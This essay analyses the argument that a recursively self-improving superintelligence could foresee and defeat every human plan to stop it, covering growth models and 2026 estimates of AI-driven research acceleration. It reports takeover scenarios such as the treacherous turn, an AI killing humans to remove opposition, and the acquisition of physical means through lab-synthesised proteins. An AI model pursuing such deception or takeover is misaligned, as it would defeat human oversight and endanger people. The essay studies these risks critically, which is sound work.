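# Recursive self-improvement and the claim that a superintelligence could anticipate and counter every plan against it

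## The argument and its premises

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) hold that people will lose the ability to stop AI at a particular point in its development. In their argument, AI systems become good enough at AI research to build better ones, which do the research better still. The process speeds up until the newest system is far more intelligent than any person. Such a system could anticipate every way people might try to switch it off, sabotage it or fight it, and prepare a counter to each. If its aims conflicted with human survival, nobody could prevent a catastrophe.

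A *superintelligence*, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. *Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. An *intelligence explosion* is a very rapid rise in capability driven by recursive self-improvement.

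### Good's argument of 1965

The phrase "intelligence explosion" comes from the British statistician I. J. Good's 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, the machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

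Connolly, Althaus and Skipper print the passage with its condition in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*. Many others drop the condition, as Barrat complains in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. Even Yudkowsky ends the quotation just before it in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a technical report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Leaving it out obscures the fact that Good treated control as an open problem from the start.

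Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture at IBM, predicted an "explosion" that might end in Utopia or in the extermination of the human race. Turing had said in 1951 that at some stage people should expect machines to take control. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, places Turing's remark near the start of a timeline of such arguments.

Good's argument is short and depends mostly on his claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. A machine that can design a better machine starts an explosion only if further improvements do not become too hard to find. Good did not argue for this at any length in the famous passage. Elsewhere in the paper, he guessed that if engineers could build a machine with ordinary human abilities, they could probably get ultraintelligence for double the cost. He also thought it "more probable than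 not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, which did not happen.

The 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. By 1998 Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", according to a biographical note that Barrat found among Good's papers. His reason was that countries would race each other, so nobody would prevent the machines from taking over. Neither this worry about failed cooperation nor anything in the paper's famous passage depends on a machine that anticipates what people will do, which is a premise later writers added.

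### The premises

The full argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. AI systems can do the research that produces better AI systems. This is false if some necessary part of the research stays beyond them, so that people still set the pace.
2. Past some threshold, the improvement feeds itself. This is false if each advance makes the next one harder to find, and does so faster than the improved systems get better at finding it.
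3. The resulting system can foresee adversarial plans, meaning courses of action by people, states or other AI systems to stop, disrupt or defeat it. This is false if some plans turn on facts that the system cannot learn, or on events that no amount of thinking can predict.
4. The system has the means and the time to counter the plans it foresees. This is false if it can see a plan coming and still lacks the equipment, the access or the hours to stop it.
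5. So no plan made after the threshold can work. One successful plan would make this false.

Premise 1 has serious backing inside the industry. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, sees a 60% or greater chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor with no people involved, in a passage quoted by akiranin, in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement now inevitable?*

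The threshold in premise 2 needs a definition, since people use "inflection point" for almost any change of pace. The argument requires an *acceleration threshold*, the strength of feedback above which AI progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers, money or chips. Bostrom's book describes a different point, the "crossover", at which the system contributes more to its own improvement than its makers and the rest of the world do together. A system could pass the crossover without passing the acceleration threshold if it did nearly all the research on its successors but the discoveries grew so hard that progress slowed down.

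There is also a gap between premises 2 and 3, because a system that is good enough at AI research to improve itself rapidly is not necessarily good at predicting opponents. Bostrom fills this gap by arguing that a system with the "superpower" of intelligence amplification could use it to acquire the other five on his list: strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. This is plausible, but it is an extra assumption, and Bostrom leaves open whether a system might have some of the six for a significant time without the rest.

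Premise 4 is also a separate claim. KIT's *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map of the book's central reasoning, describes the system as having the "cognitive and physical means" to bring people and resources under its control, but having the cognitive means does not imply having the physical ones.

Three scenarios that Yudkowsky sketches show most clearly how premises 2 and 4 interact. In the "intelligence fizzle", reinvested effort brings ever smaller gains and life goes on much as before. In the "intelligence combustion", which Yudkowsky roughly attributes to the economist Robin Hanson, AI gradually takes over more of the world's mental work, and the economy comes to double in somewhere between a month and a year. Improvement feeds on itself, but the upheaval happens "on a timescale which gives humans some chance to react". That chance disappears only in the "intelligence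 explosion", where one system rewrites its own software, or buys or steals far more computing power, and becomes clever enough to design working proteins. It emails the designs to laboratories that synthesise them, some within seventy-two hours, and uses the products to build molecular factories. Most of that story is about how the system quickly obtains the means to act, so Yudkowsky evidently did not think that intelligence alone would be enough.

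A system that has just crossed the acceleration threshold is not yet a superintelligence, and it may own nothing. The premises therefore rule out only plans that people make after the system has grown enough for premises 3 and 4 to hold. Whether that growth takes a weekend or a decade matters a great deal in practice.

All five steps concern what the system *could* do. A catastrophe also requires that the system have goals incompatible with human welfare, and proponents argue for that separately. Yudkowsky relies on two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that a highly intelligent system can have almost any goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that most goals give a system reason to acquire matter, energy and other general-purpose resources, including those that people need. A reader could accept the argument about capability and doubt the one about goals, or the reverse.

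### The strong claim and the weaker claim

Premises 3 and 4 leave open how many plans the system foresees and counters, so they fit two quite different claims. The *strong claim* is that past the threshold, the system has a working counter to every possible adversarial plan. The *weaker claim* is that past the threshold, the system can defeat the plans its opponents would actually attempt.

Suppose a bank's head of security claims that no conceivable theft could succeed. Forty years without a loss would not establish this, because the next thief may try something new. She would need an argument that covers every theft, including those nobody has thought of yet. If she claims only that the bank can stop the thieves it actually faces, the forty years are excellent evidence, as are facts about who robs banks, what tools they bring and how often they get caught. A single successful theft by some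 freakish method would disprove the first claim, but the second might still be a fair description of the bank.

The same holds for AI, where the strong claim implies the weaker one but not the reverse. A proof that some events are unpredictable, or that some plan has no counter, would refute the strong claim but might not affect the weaker one, since the people in charge may never think of that plan or may fail to agree on it. A long run of victories by AI systems over human opponents would support the weaker claim but barely support the strong one.

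Step 5 as written needs the strong claim. The weaker claim supports only the conclusion that the plans people would actually make after the threshold would fail. That conclusion is still worrying, because people would try a limited number of plans, probably late and while quarrelling among themselves, and a system that could defeat those plans would not need to counter any others.

### Who asserts what

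The strong claim is rarer in print than its critics suggest, but an author who posts as A. Nobody makes it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who worry about AI risk. A. Nobody argues that billionaires could not survive a hostile AI in their bunkers because "every move humans could make has already been anticipated, modeled, and neutralized", and derives this from "the very nature of superintelligence". That conclusion does not follow from the standard definition, under which a superintelligence is much better than people at nearly everything but need not anticipate everything. An intellect could outperform every human forecaster by a wide margin and still be wrong about many things.

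In another post, *Capitalism as the Catalyst for AGI-Induced Human Extinction*, A. Nobody argues that even a benevolent system would expect people to try to destroy it and, being more intelligent, would act first. This argument moves directly from intelligence to timing and skips premise 4. A third essay, on war between AI systems, is more careful. The attacker's plan is supposed to cover "every possible restoration point" from which its rival might return, but A. Nobody concedes that hidden copies might survive, so the winner would have to keep watching for them and suppressing them. A. Nobody also calls the whole subject speculation. The essay ends up with something close to the weaker claim, that the attacker wins without having closed off every possibility beforehand.

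Critics most often attribute the strong claim to Bostrom, but the sentence of his that resembles it is conditional. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book, describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes once it is strong. Bostrom writes that if the AI already has a decisive strategic advantage at that stage, "any attempt to stop it will fail". The book defines this advantage as a lead in technology and other assets large enough to achieve complete world domination, so the failure of all resistance follows almost by definition. An AI without the advantage might hide its intentions until it was strong enough, but it would have reason to do so only if people could still stop it.

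The book's chapter on superpowers is also more guarded than its reputation suggests. In its takeover scenario the AI forms a "robust plan", which Bostrom asks readers to assume is not so stupid that people today could foresee how it must fail. He lists overcoming intelligent opposition as one use of strategic skill. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of the chapter, says that the AI perhaps begins the final phase by killing the humans to remove opposition. Removing opponents before they can act is different from being able to counter whatever they try. Bostrom concludes more generally that a superintelligence would *likely* reshape the Earth's resources to suit its goals, at least where it has no intellectual peers and people have not arranged effective safety measures in advance. Neither exception would be needed if the AI could counter everything.

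In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, Sotos (2021) takes Bostrom to mean that a superintelligence would foresee and evade all human defences, and objects that physical bottlenecks would leave it vulnerable for a time. This may be a good objection to the strong claim, but Bostrom's text supports only the weaker one, and only with conditions.

Yudkowsky also holds the weaker claim. He writes that because an AI "can potentially grow" quickly by human standards, strategies that rely on people reacting to AIs, and then restraining or punishing them, are "unlikely to be successful in the long run". Both phrases are hedged, and the claim is about reacting after the fact. He comes closest to describing an AI that counters plans when he compares AI to the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Enrico Fermi's team controlled the reactor's uranium pile with rods covered in cadmium,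 which absorbs neutrons. Yudkowsky remarks that uranium bricks do not try to push the rod back out, whereas a rational agent looks for ways round an obstacle. This is a reason to expect resistance, but not to expect that the agent has found a way round every possible obstacle before anyone puts one there.

Others make the weaker claim about many systems rather than one. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* sets out the standard case for AI risk before criticising it. One step in that case is that badly motivated superhuman systems, in the numbers likely to exist, would be "capable of taking control over the future from humans".

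Some people apply the same reasoning about runaway advantage to a government or company. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. Those in the "dominance doctrine" camp expect the first builder of superintelligence to keep control of it and to become able to neutralise its rivals' defences using few resources. Those in the "extinction doctrine" camp largely share the forecast of rapid progress, but expect the builder to lose control of the superintelligence. Those in the "replacement doctrine" camp think AI will automate much human work without letting anyone overpower everyone else. They disagree with the argument at premise 2 or premise 4, before the question of foresight arises.

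Because the argument has so many steps, it is easy to avoid a difficulty with one by pointing to another. Yudkowsky describes a circular debate in which one person says that an intelligence explosion does not matter because monitoring will prevent it, another says that failed monitoring does not matter because an explosion is impossible, and nobody fully examines either claim. He proposes starting with growth alone and asking how fast a system could improve itself if it tried as hard as it could and met no obstacles beyond those already in the world.

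## When self-improvement feeds on itself

Premise 2 is that AI improvement feeds itself past some threshold. This premise is only about growth, and researchers have worked it out mathematically more fully than any other part of the argument. People often call the threshold an "inflection point", which can mislead because the term means something else in mathematics.

### What "inflection point" means

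In calculus, an inflection point is where a curve stops bending upward and starts bending downward, or the reverse. Many growth processes follow an S-curve, in which growth speeds up until the inflection point, then slows and levels off. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, therefore places the inflection point late in an intelligence explosion, when the system is already running out of room to improve. People who warn that AI is nearing an inflection point usually mean instead that progress is about to speed up.

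The argument depends on progress passthe acceleration threshold, after which it speeds up by itself. Here, "speeds up" means that the percentage growth rate rises. A system that improves by 50% one year and 60% the next is speeding up. One that improves by 50% and then 40% is slowing down, even though its absolute gain is larger in the second year (it goes from 100 to 150, then to 210). Both curves bend upward throughout, so neither has a mathematical inflection point.

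Full automation of AI research is a separate event from runaway self-improvement. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes the hypothesis that AI able to run the whole development cycle would set off a runaway loop. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, argue that automation doesn't guarantee this, because diminishing returns or a scarce input could limit the loop. They add that people might keep doing some of the research even after AI became able to do all of it, because of regulation or slow adoption.

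The acceleration threshold is also different from the point of no return, after which people can no longer stop or redirect the process. The threshold is defined with chips, money and staff held constant, but people can take these away. Cunningham and colleagues write that political and social barriers could stop a technically feasible acceleration "in its tracks". They cite at least 20 American data centre projects that fell through after local opposition in the first three months of 2026. Ord lists possible restrictions on recursive self-improvement, such as monthly speed limits on capability and compulsory pauses, which would be pointless if crossing the threshold ended human control by itself.

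People could also lose control even if AI never crosses the threshold. Ord considers a case in which AI makes research ten times faster but leaves the shape of the curve unchanged. Each year would then bring a decade of progress, which might be more than any government or company could manage.

The mathematician John von Neumann thought there was another threshold, a "critical size" below which machines could build only machines simpler than themselves and above which they could build more complex ones. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) applies this idea to AI. A system could exceed the critical size and still fall short of the acceleration threshold if each successor brought a smaller improvement than the last.

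### The growth equation

Let A stand for the capability of an AI system and dA/dt for the rate at which it improves. The usual model of a system that works on its own improvement is

dA/dt = k × A^r

where k sets the pace and r is the strength of the feedback. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, k × A^(r−1). If r is below 1, that exponent is negative, so growth slows in percentage terms as A rises. If r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays at k and A grows exponentially. If r is above 1, the growth rate climbs as A climbs, and A reaches infinity on a finite date. The acceleration threshold is therefore r = 1.

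Suppose that A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year. The equation then gives these values:

| Year | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 13 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 | 19 | 55 | 3,100 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

For r = 1.2 the solution is A = 1/(1 − 0.2t)^5, which becomes infinite at year five, when the bracket reaches zero. But in the first row, after one year, the three systems are so close that rough measurements of AI capability could hardly tell them apart, although growth will fade in one and another is heading for infinity.

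Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects the infinity to happen. The equation must stop describing the world before it reaches that point, but it can fit well for a long time until then. The economist Michael Kremer found that over the last million years, the growth rate of the human population was roughly proportional to its size, which corresponds to r = 2. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues extended a curve of this kind and got an infinite population in November 2026, but *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) noted a month before that date that the population was still finite.

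Cunningham and colleagues reserve the phrase "intelligence explosion" for capabilities going to infinity in finite time, and call growth above the threshold "self-sustaining acceleration". Good used "intelligence explosion" more loosely, to mean a very rapid rise that need not be infinite.

The value of r comes from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In it, the pace of discovery depends on the number of researchers, L, and on what they already know, A:

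dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ, at most 1, accounts for duplicated work, which means that twice as many researchers discover less than twice as much. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. With a constant number of human researchers, r is 1 − β, which is always below 1, so even steady exponential growth requires an ever-growing human workforce.

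Suppose AI does all the research, and A measures how efficiently it uses its chips. Doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A. Substituting this into Jones's equation increases r to 1 + λ − β. This exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, meaning that the extra researchers speed up discovery by more than the growing difficulty of the work slows it down. Many papers write this condition as λ/β > 1.

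This also shows how a fully automated laboratory could fall short of the threshold. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, then r is 1.2 and the laboratory's progress heads toward infinity. If β is 0.8 instead, r is 0.8 and progress fades, even though no human is slowing the work.

### Adding up the feedback

Real AI development has more than one feedback path, and Cunningham and colleagues give a rule for combining them. The rule uses *elasticity*, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay the same. The strength of a path is the product of the elasticities of its steps. Progress accelerates by itself if the strengths of all the paths add up to more than one.

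Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 1% gain in the efficiency of AI algorithms directly speeds up further discovery by 0.3%, because researchers can build on it. The gain also makes AI systems 0.8% more capable, and each 1% of capability speeds up discovery by 0.5%. This adds 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, for a total of 0.7. Because the total is below 1, progress fades. If AI became more useful in the laboratory and the 0.5 rose to 0.9, the contribution from capability would be 0.72 and the total would be 1.02, just above the threshold. This total is r in the growth equation. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated that the real total is below 1 but rising.

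Better AI can also speed up its own improvement by earning revenue that buys more chips and data. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that this economic loop can combine with the technological one to overcome diminishing returns. In one of their simulations, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors produce infinite growth within six years. Whether AI has crossed the threshold therefore depends partly on what counts as an outside input, which includes chips bought by an investor but not chips bought with the system's own earnings, since those are part of the loop.

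Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a closely related condition by another route. He defines a "reproduction number", much like the one epidemiologists use for how many people each patient infects:

R = χ × a / σ

The gain a measures how much an improvement in AI's research ability could raise later research productivity. Only a fraction χ of that gain remains after testing, integration, training and deployment, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. A small improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles when R is above 1, but its effect fades when R is below 1.

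In Burtsev's basic model, spending more on research does not change R, because the benefits arrive faster but the easier discoveries also run out faster, and the two effects cancel. So a laboratory could make rapid progress for years without crossing the threshold. It could also cross the threshold without noticing, because amplification is slow when R is just above 1. The threshold does not correspond to any particular level of intelligence. A brilliant system whose ideas got stuck in testing could be below it even if a modest system in an efficient research organisation was above it.

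Several systems or companies can also cross the threshold together, even if none could cross it alone. Suppose each of two laboratories has a reproduction number of 0.7 on its own and picks up gains worth another 0.4 from the other's published work, software and departing staff. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they could, because their combined number is 1.1. Burtsev proves this result for any number of laboratories. People watching each laboratory separately could therefore miss an acceleration across the whole industry, a case that differs from the usual argument about one AI rewriting itself.

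### How long each trip round the loop takes

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, whereas AI systems arrive one after another. A new model can take months to design, train and test before it helps build its successor. Ord calls the length of this cycle the *generation time*, and shows that whether growth can head for infinity depends on it.

Suppose each cycle of self-improvement always takes one year, and each new system improves on the last by a larger factor, first 2, then 4, then 8, and so on. The system is 1,024 times as capable after four years and 32,768 times as capable after five. This is faster than exponential growth, but however large the improvements become, capability is still finite on any given date, because the system has completed a finite number of cycles and each has added a finite amount.

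To reach infinity, the system would have to complete infinitely many rounds of self-improvement in a finite time. The rounds would have to shorten quickly enough that their lengths add up to a finite total. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, add up to two years. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit, so the system would never finish them all. If the rounds shorten fast enough, even small, diminishing gains can be enough, provided that the gains add up without limit.

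Ord illustrates this with a simple version of a model from Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). Suppose that computers take two years to double in speed and that AI researchers running on them do all the work of designing the next ones. After the first doubling, the researchers think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year. The third takes six months, the fourth three months, and so on. Because 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4, speed becomes infinite at year four.

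Suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because factories need that long to make new chips. The first four doublings go as before and end at year 3.75. The fifth would have taken about six weeks, but now takes three months and ends at year four. By then the computers are 32 times as fast as at the start, instead of infinitely fast. After that they double every three months, a 16-fold gain each year, so growth is still very fast but no longer accelerating.

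In Solomonoff's own version, the cost of computing halves every four years at first, while a fixed annual budget buys more and more artificial computer scientists. His equations reach infinity in four to five years, or in about eleven if the budget is a tenth as large. He took this as a sign that the equations break down. "Though infinity is a bit high," he wrote, growth of at least a hundredfold in those eleven years seemed very likely. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, was similarly cautious about a "Recursive Moore's Law" in one of his own essays, saying he had meant it to illustrate positive feedback, not to describe a plausible situation.

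Some minimum generation time seems very likely. In Ord's examples, a loop takes decades for a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology, months for better training methods, and seconds for changes to the software around a model. He expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements quickly if everything else stays the same. Testing may also take longer as systems get more powerful, and *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) lists rising validation costs among the factors that could slow growth. In Burtsev's model, the delay limits the speed of growth regardless of research effort. If R is 2 and each cycle takes six months, a small gain can double at most once every six months.

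Generation time also matters for premise 4, because it is roughly how long people have to examine a new system before it builds another. They would have two chances a year to do this if each loop took six months, but almost none if it took an hour.

### What ends the acceleration

Growth above the threshold lasts only as long as the feedback stays strong, and several things could weaken it.

The most general limit on self-improvement is that ideas get harder to find. Researchers can discover each idea only once, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives examples of easy gains that AI research has already used up, such as removing duplicated text from training data. In the paper's model, research capacity depends on how much computing the AI can effectively use and how quickly the tasks that only people can do disappear. The slower of the two sets the pace,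 so cheaper AI researchers would help little if people still had to do an essential part of the work.

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, uses this kind of resistance to argue against an intelligence explosion. He starts from a formula of Bostrom's, in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to improvement. If recalcitrance stays constant while a smarter system puts in more effort, growth is exponential. But if recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence, the added effort and the added resistance increasingly cancel out. The system then gains about the same amount each year, as it would with r = 0 in the growth equation.

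Benthall then asks how recalcitrant prediction would be. He identifies four ways for a system to predict better. It can calculate more accurately, but only until its calculations are perfect. It can calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware. It could start from better assumptions, but it has no intelligent way to choose them without evidence. It can use better data, but it has to collect them. Self-modification alone therefore soon runs into limits, and getting better hardware or data depends on the outside world.

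Benthall admits that this is "not a decisive argument", and it has two large gaps. He does not show that today's systems are near the limit of a perfect calculation, and a system could accelerate for a long time before it got close. His argument is also about an agent that has only itself to work on, while the loop in an AI company includes buying faster chips, running experiments and training each model on new data. For that loop, the question is how quickly the costs of chips and data rise, which Benthall does not answer. His point about data may weaken premise 3, on foresight, more than premise 2.

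Computing power is a more specific obstacle. AI researchers test their ideas by training models, and a shortage of chips for those experiments could leave millions of artificial researchers waiting. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reviews the evidence and finds it mixed. The limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments need proportionally more computing as the largest models grow, but nobody yet knows whether they do. Cunningham and colleagues discuss the related problem that some algorithmic improvements help mainly in very large models. In the extreme case, automated researchers could discover much better algorithms but have to wait for enough chips to benefit from them.

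Even with plenty of chips, some work has to happen in order. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). No number of engineers will double the factory's productivity within ten minutes, because they have to identify, install and test each round of changes before starting the next. AI experiments also have steps that must wait for earlier ones, and a million AI researchers would need ways to avoid repeating each other's work.

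Trammell argues that the outcome depends on how fast the tools for dividing up research improve. If they keep pace with the number of AI researchers, the usual models hold. If they lag behind that number but still improve faster than the technology they serve, an explosion happens more slowly. If they improve only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely. Trammell still expects an explosion of some kind, so his argument works better as a claim about timing than as an objection to premise 2.

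AI may also speed up only part of the work. If two processes each account for half the cost of training a model and AI can improve only one, making that process free would only halve the total cost. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" in such cases, in which feedback exceeds the threshold for a while and then weakens as the part AI hasn't improved comes to account for most of the cost. A shortage of good training data could have a similar effect. Davidson and colleagues, however, find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation spreads quickly enough to the tasks that cause them.

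Burtsev combines several of these ideas by assuming a "frontier", a level of capability that the current approach to AI cannot exceed. Research gets harder as the system approaches it, without limit, so R must eventually fall below 1. He marks human-level AI halfway to the frontier and superintelligence at 80% of the way, and assumes that each improvement takes six months to speed up research. Without any feedback, he sets the pace so that human-level AI arrives in 24 years. Then he varies the gain, a:

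| Scenario | Gain (a) | Years to human-level AI | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 24 | 96 |
| Never above the threshold | 0.5 | 21 | 74 |
| Slightly above it for a time | 3 | 13 | 25 |
| Strong but temporary | 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| Very strong | 15 | 4.5 | 4.95 |

Burtsev stresses that these figures are illustrations, because nobody has measured the quantities behind them. But they show that even a temporary acceleration can have a large effect. With a gain of 3, R peaks only a few percent above 1 and drops back well before human-level AI, yet superintelligence arrives 71 years earlier than it would without feedback. With a gain of 6, R has fallen to 0.6 by the time the system becomes superintelligent. Limits on acceleration are therefore weak reassurance unless they take effect early. A new approach to AI could also move the frontier outward and start the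 process again.

### How high the curve goes

Burtsev's model cannot show that feedback leads to superintelligence, because he chose where to put the mark. If he had put it beyond the frontier, no amount of feedback would have reached it. The growth equation cannot show this either, because it describes how fast A rises and contains no ceiling.

Ord suggests that the laws of physics, the best possible silicon chip, or the best that present kinds of neural network can do might set the ceiling on self-improvement. Growth could also stall much earlier because data on some subjects is lacking or because the system that started the process has flaws. In his view, an intelligence explosion might end far below the level of an optimal reasoner, and even an optimal reasoner would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. He observes that discussions of recursive self-improvement sometimes tacitly assume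 that an explosion would stop only at the limits of intelligence, and then treat the resulting system as omniscient or perfectly rational.

What A measures also matters. In most of these models it is efficiency, so the number of AI researchers that a given stock of chips can run explodes, but each one may be no cleverer than before. Ord regards this as a lower bound, since AI could also work on its own intelligence. But some measures can rise without limit and still mean little. For example, if a system's average time between mistakes on a set of tasks became infinite, that would only show that it does those tasks perfectly, and another system might still do harder ones.

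Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter elsewhere. The self-improvement loop needs only the narrow ones. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely to come first in work that computers can easily check, such as software and mathematics, though it could spill over into other fields. Predictions of what a government or a rival will do are much harder to check, because the outcome may come months later and only once. This difficulty is one reason for the gap between premises 2 and 3.

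## How strong the loop is now

In 2026 several groups tried to measure how much AI speeds up its own development. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which showed outsiders its internal data but withheld most of it from the public.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, the computing used to train models, headcount and Anthropic's own use of AI. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models.

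METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR said it would not be surprised by a multiple nearer 1.3 or 3. The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many standard tests into one score. Since October 2025, that score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

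That interval understates the uncertainty. Other ways of analysing the same data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

The scores might also reflect a single jump. Claude Mythos, a larger class of model than Anthropic's earlier ones, scored unusually well. Mowshowitz (2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*) grants that the public models alone fit a single jump followed by progress at the old pace, but argues that the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out. On the discussion site LessWrong, dprkay (2026, *dprkay's Shortform*) replotted the scores and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old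 one fits them quite well. A jump that came from building a bigger model would not be evidence of feedback, so on this reading less of the speed-up could be attributed to feedback.

METR's view of the cause is harder to check. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this judgment substantially uncertain. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. The reasons for the 80% estimate are not public. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other AI developers. METR adds that much of this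 evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even readers who saw all of it might not reach a firm conclusion.

METR also reviewed a risk report Anthropic published in August. Anthropic's safety policy sets a warning threshold at a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to AI. The public report stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was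 low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the warning threshold.

Anthropic's warning threshold differs from the acceleration threshold, because a company can double its pace with AI's help and still need more chips and staff to sustain that pace.

### Fifteen percent and nine percent

In September 2026, seven weeks before METR's assessment, Cunningham and colleagues used public data to estimate how close AI progress is to sustaining its own acceleration. They concluded that this would require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimated the actual gain at about 9%.

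One point is a small step, equal to the gain from Claude Opus 4.7 to its successor, Claude Opus 4.8. Past models suggest that gaining a point takes roughly 15% more training compute or roughly 15% more efficient algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues also assume that a given percentage increase in research effort eventually makes algorithms more efficient by the same percentage, because both were roughly tripling each year. Each new point therefore has to raise research effort by about 15% to produce the next one.

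The 9% estimate is based on the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. At the start, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster, and Becker and colleagues had found that it slowed experienced programmers down. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting that AI made them four times as productive. A gain of 9% per point, compounded over 16 points, multiplies productivity by about four. At that rate, each point of progress helps to produce about 0.6 of another.

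The 9% is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. Human labour is also only one input to research, so making people four times as fast does not make research four times as fast. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey of model use, partly for its sample size and framing, and concluded that it provided little evidence about risk. But if recent models help researchers much more than the early ones did, the latest points could be worth well over 9% each.

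Counts of computer code are also hard to interpret. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa, a researcher at METR, still infers that researchers may be more than twice as productive. If writing code used to take half of an engineer's time, and every piece of code still needed as much other work as before, even instant coding could only double output. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that the other work has sped up too, though it could also mean that much of the extra code is worth little. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

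Cunningham and colleagues describe another way to estimate the gain, which suggests a smaller one. Studies from 2023 imply that one extra point is worth as much as 15% to 30% more AI workers. The benefit to research as a whole is that percentage multiplied by the share of the research budget spent on running those workers. For research as a whole to gain 15%, that share would have to be between half and all of the budget. The companies do not publish this share, but it was probably still small in 2026, though OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

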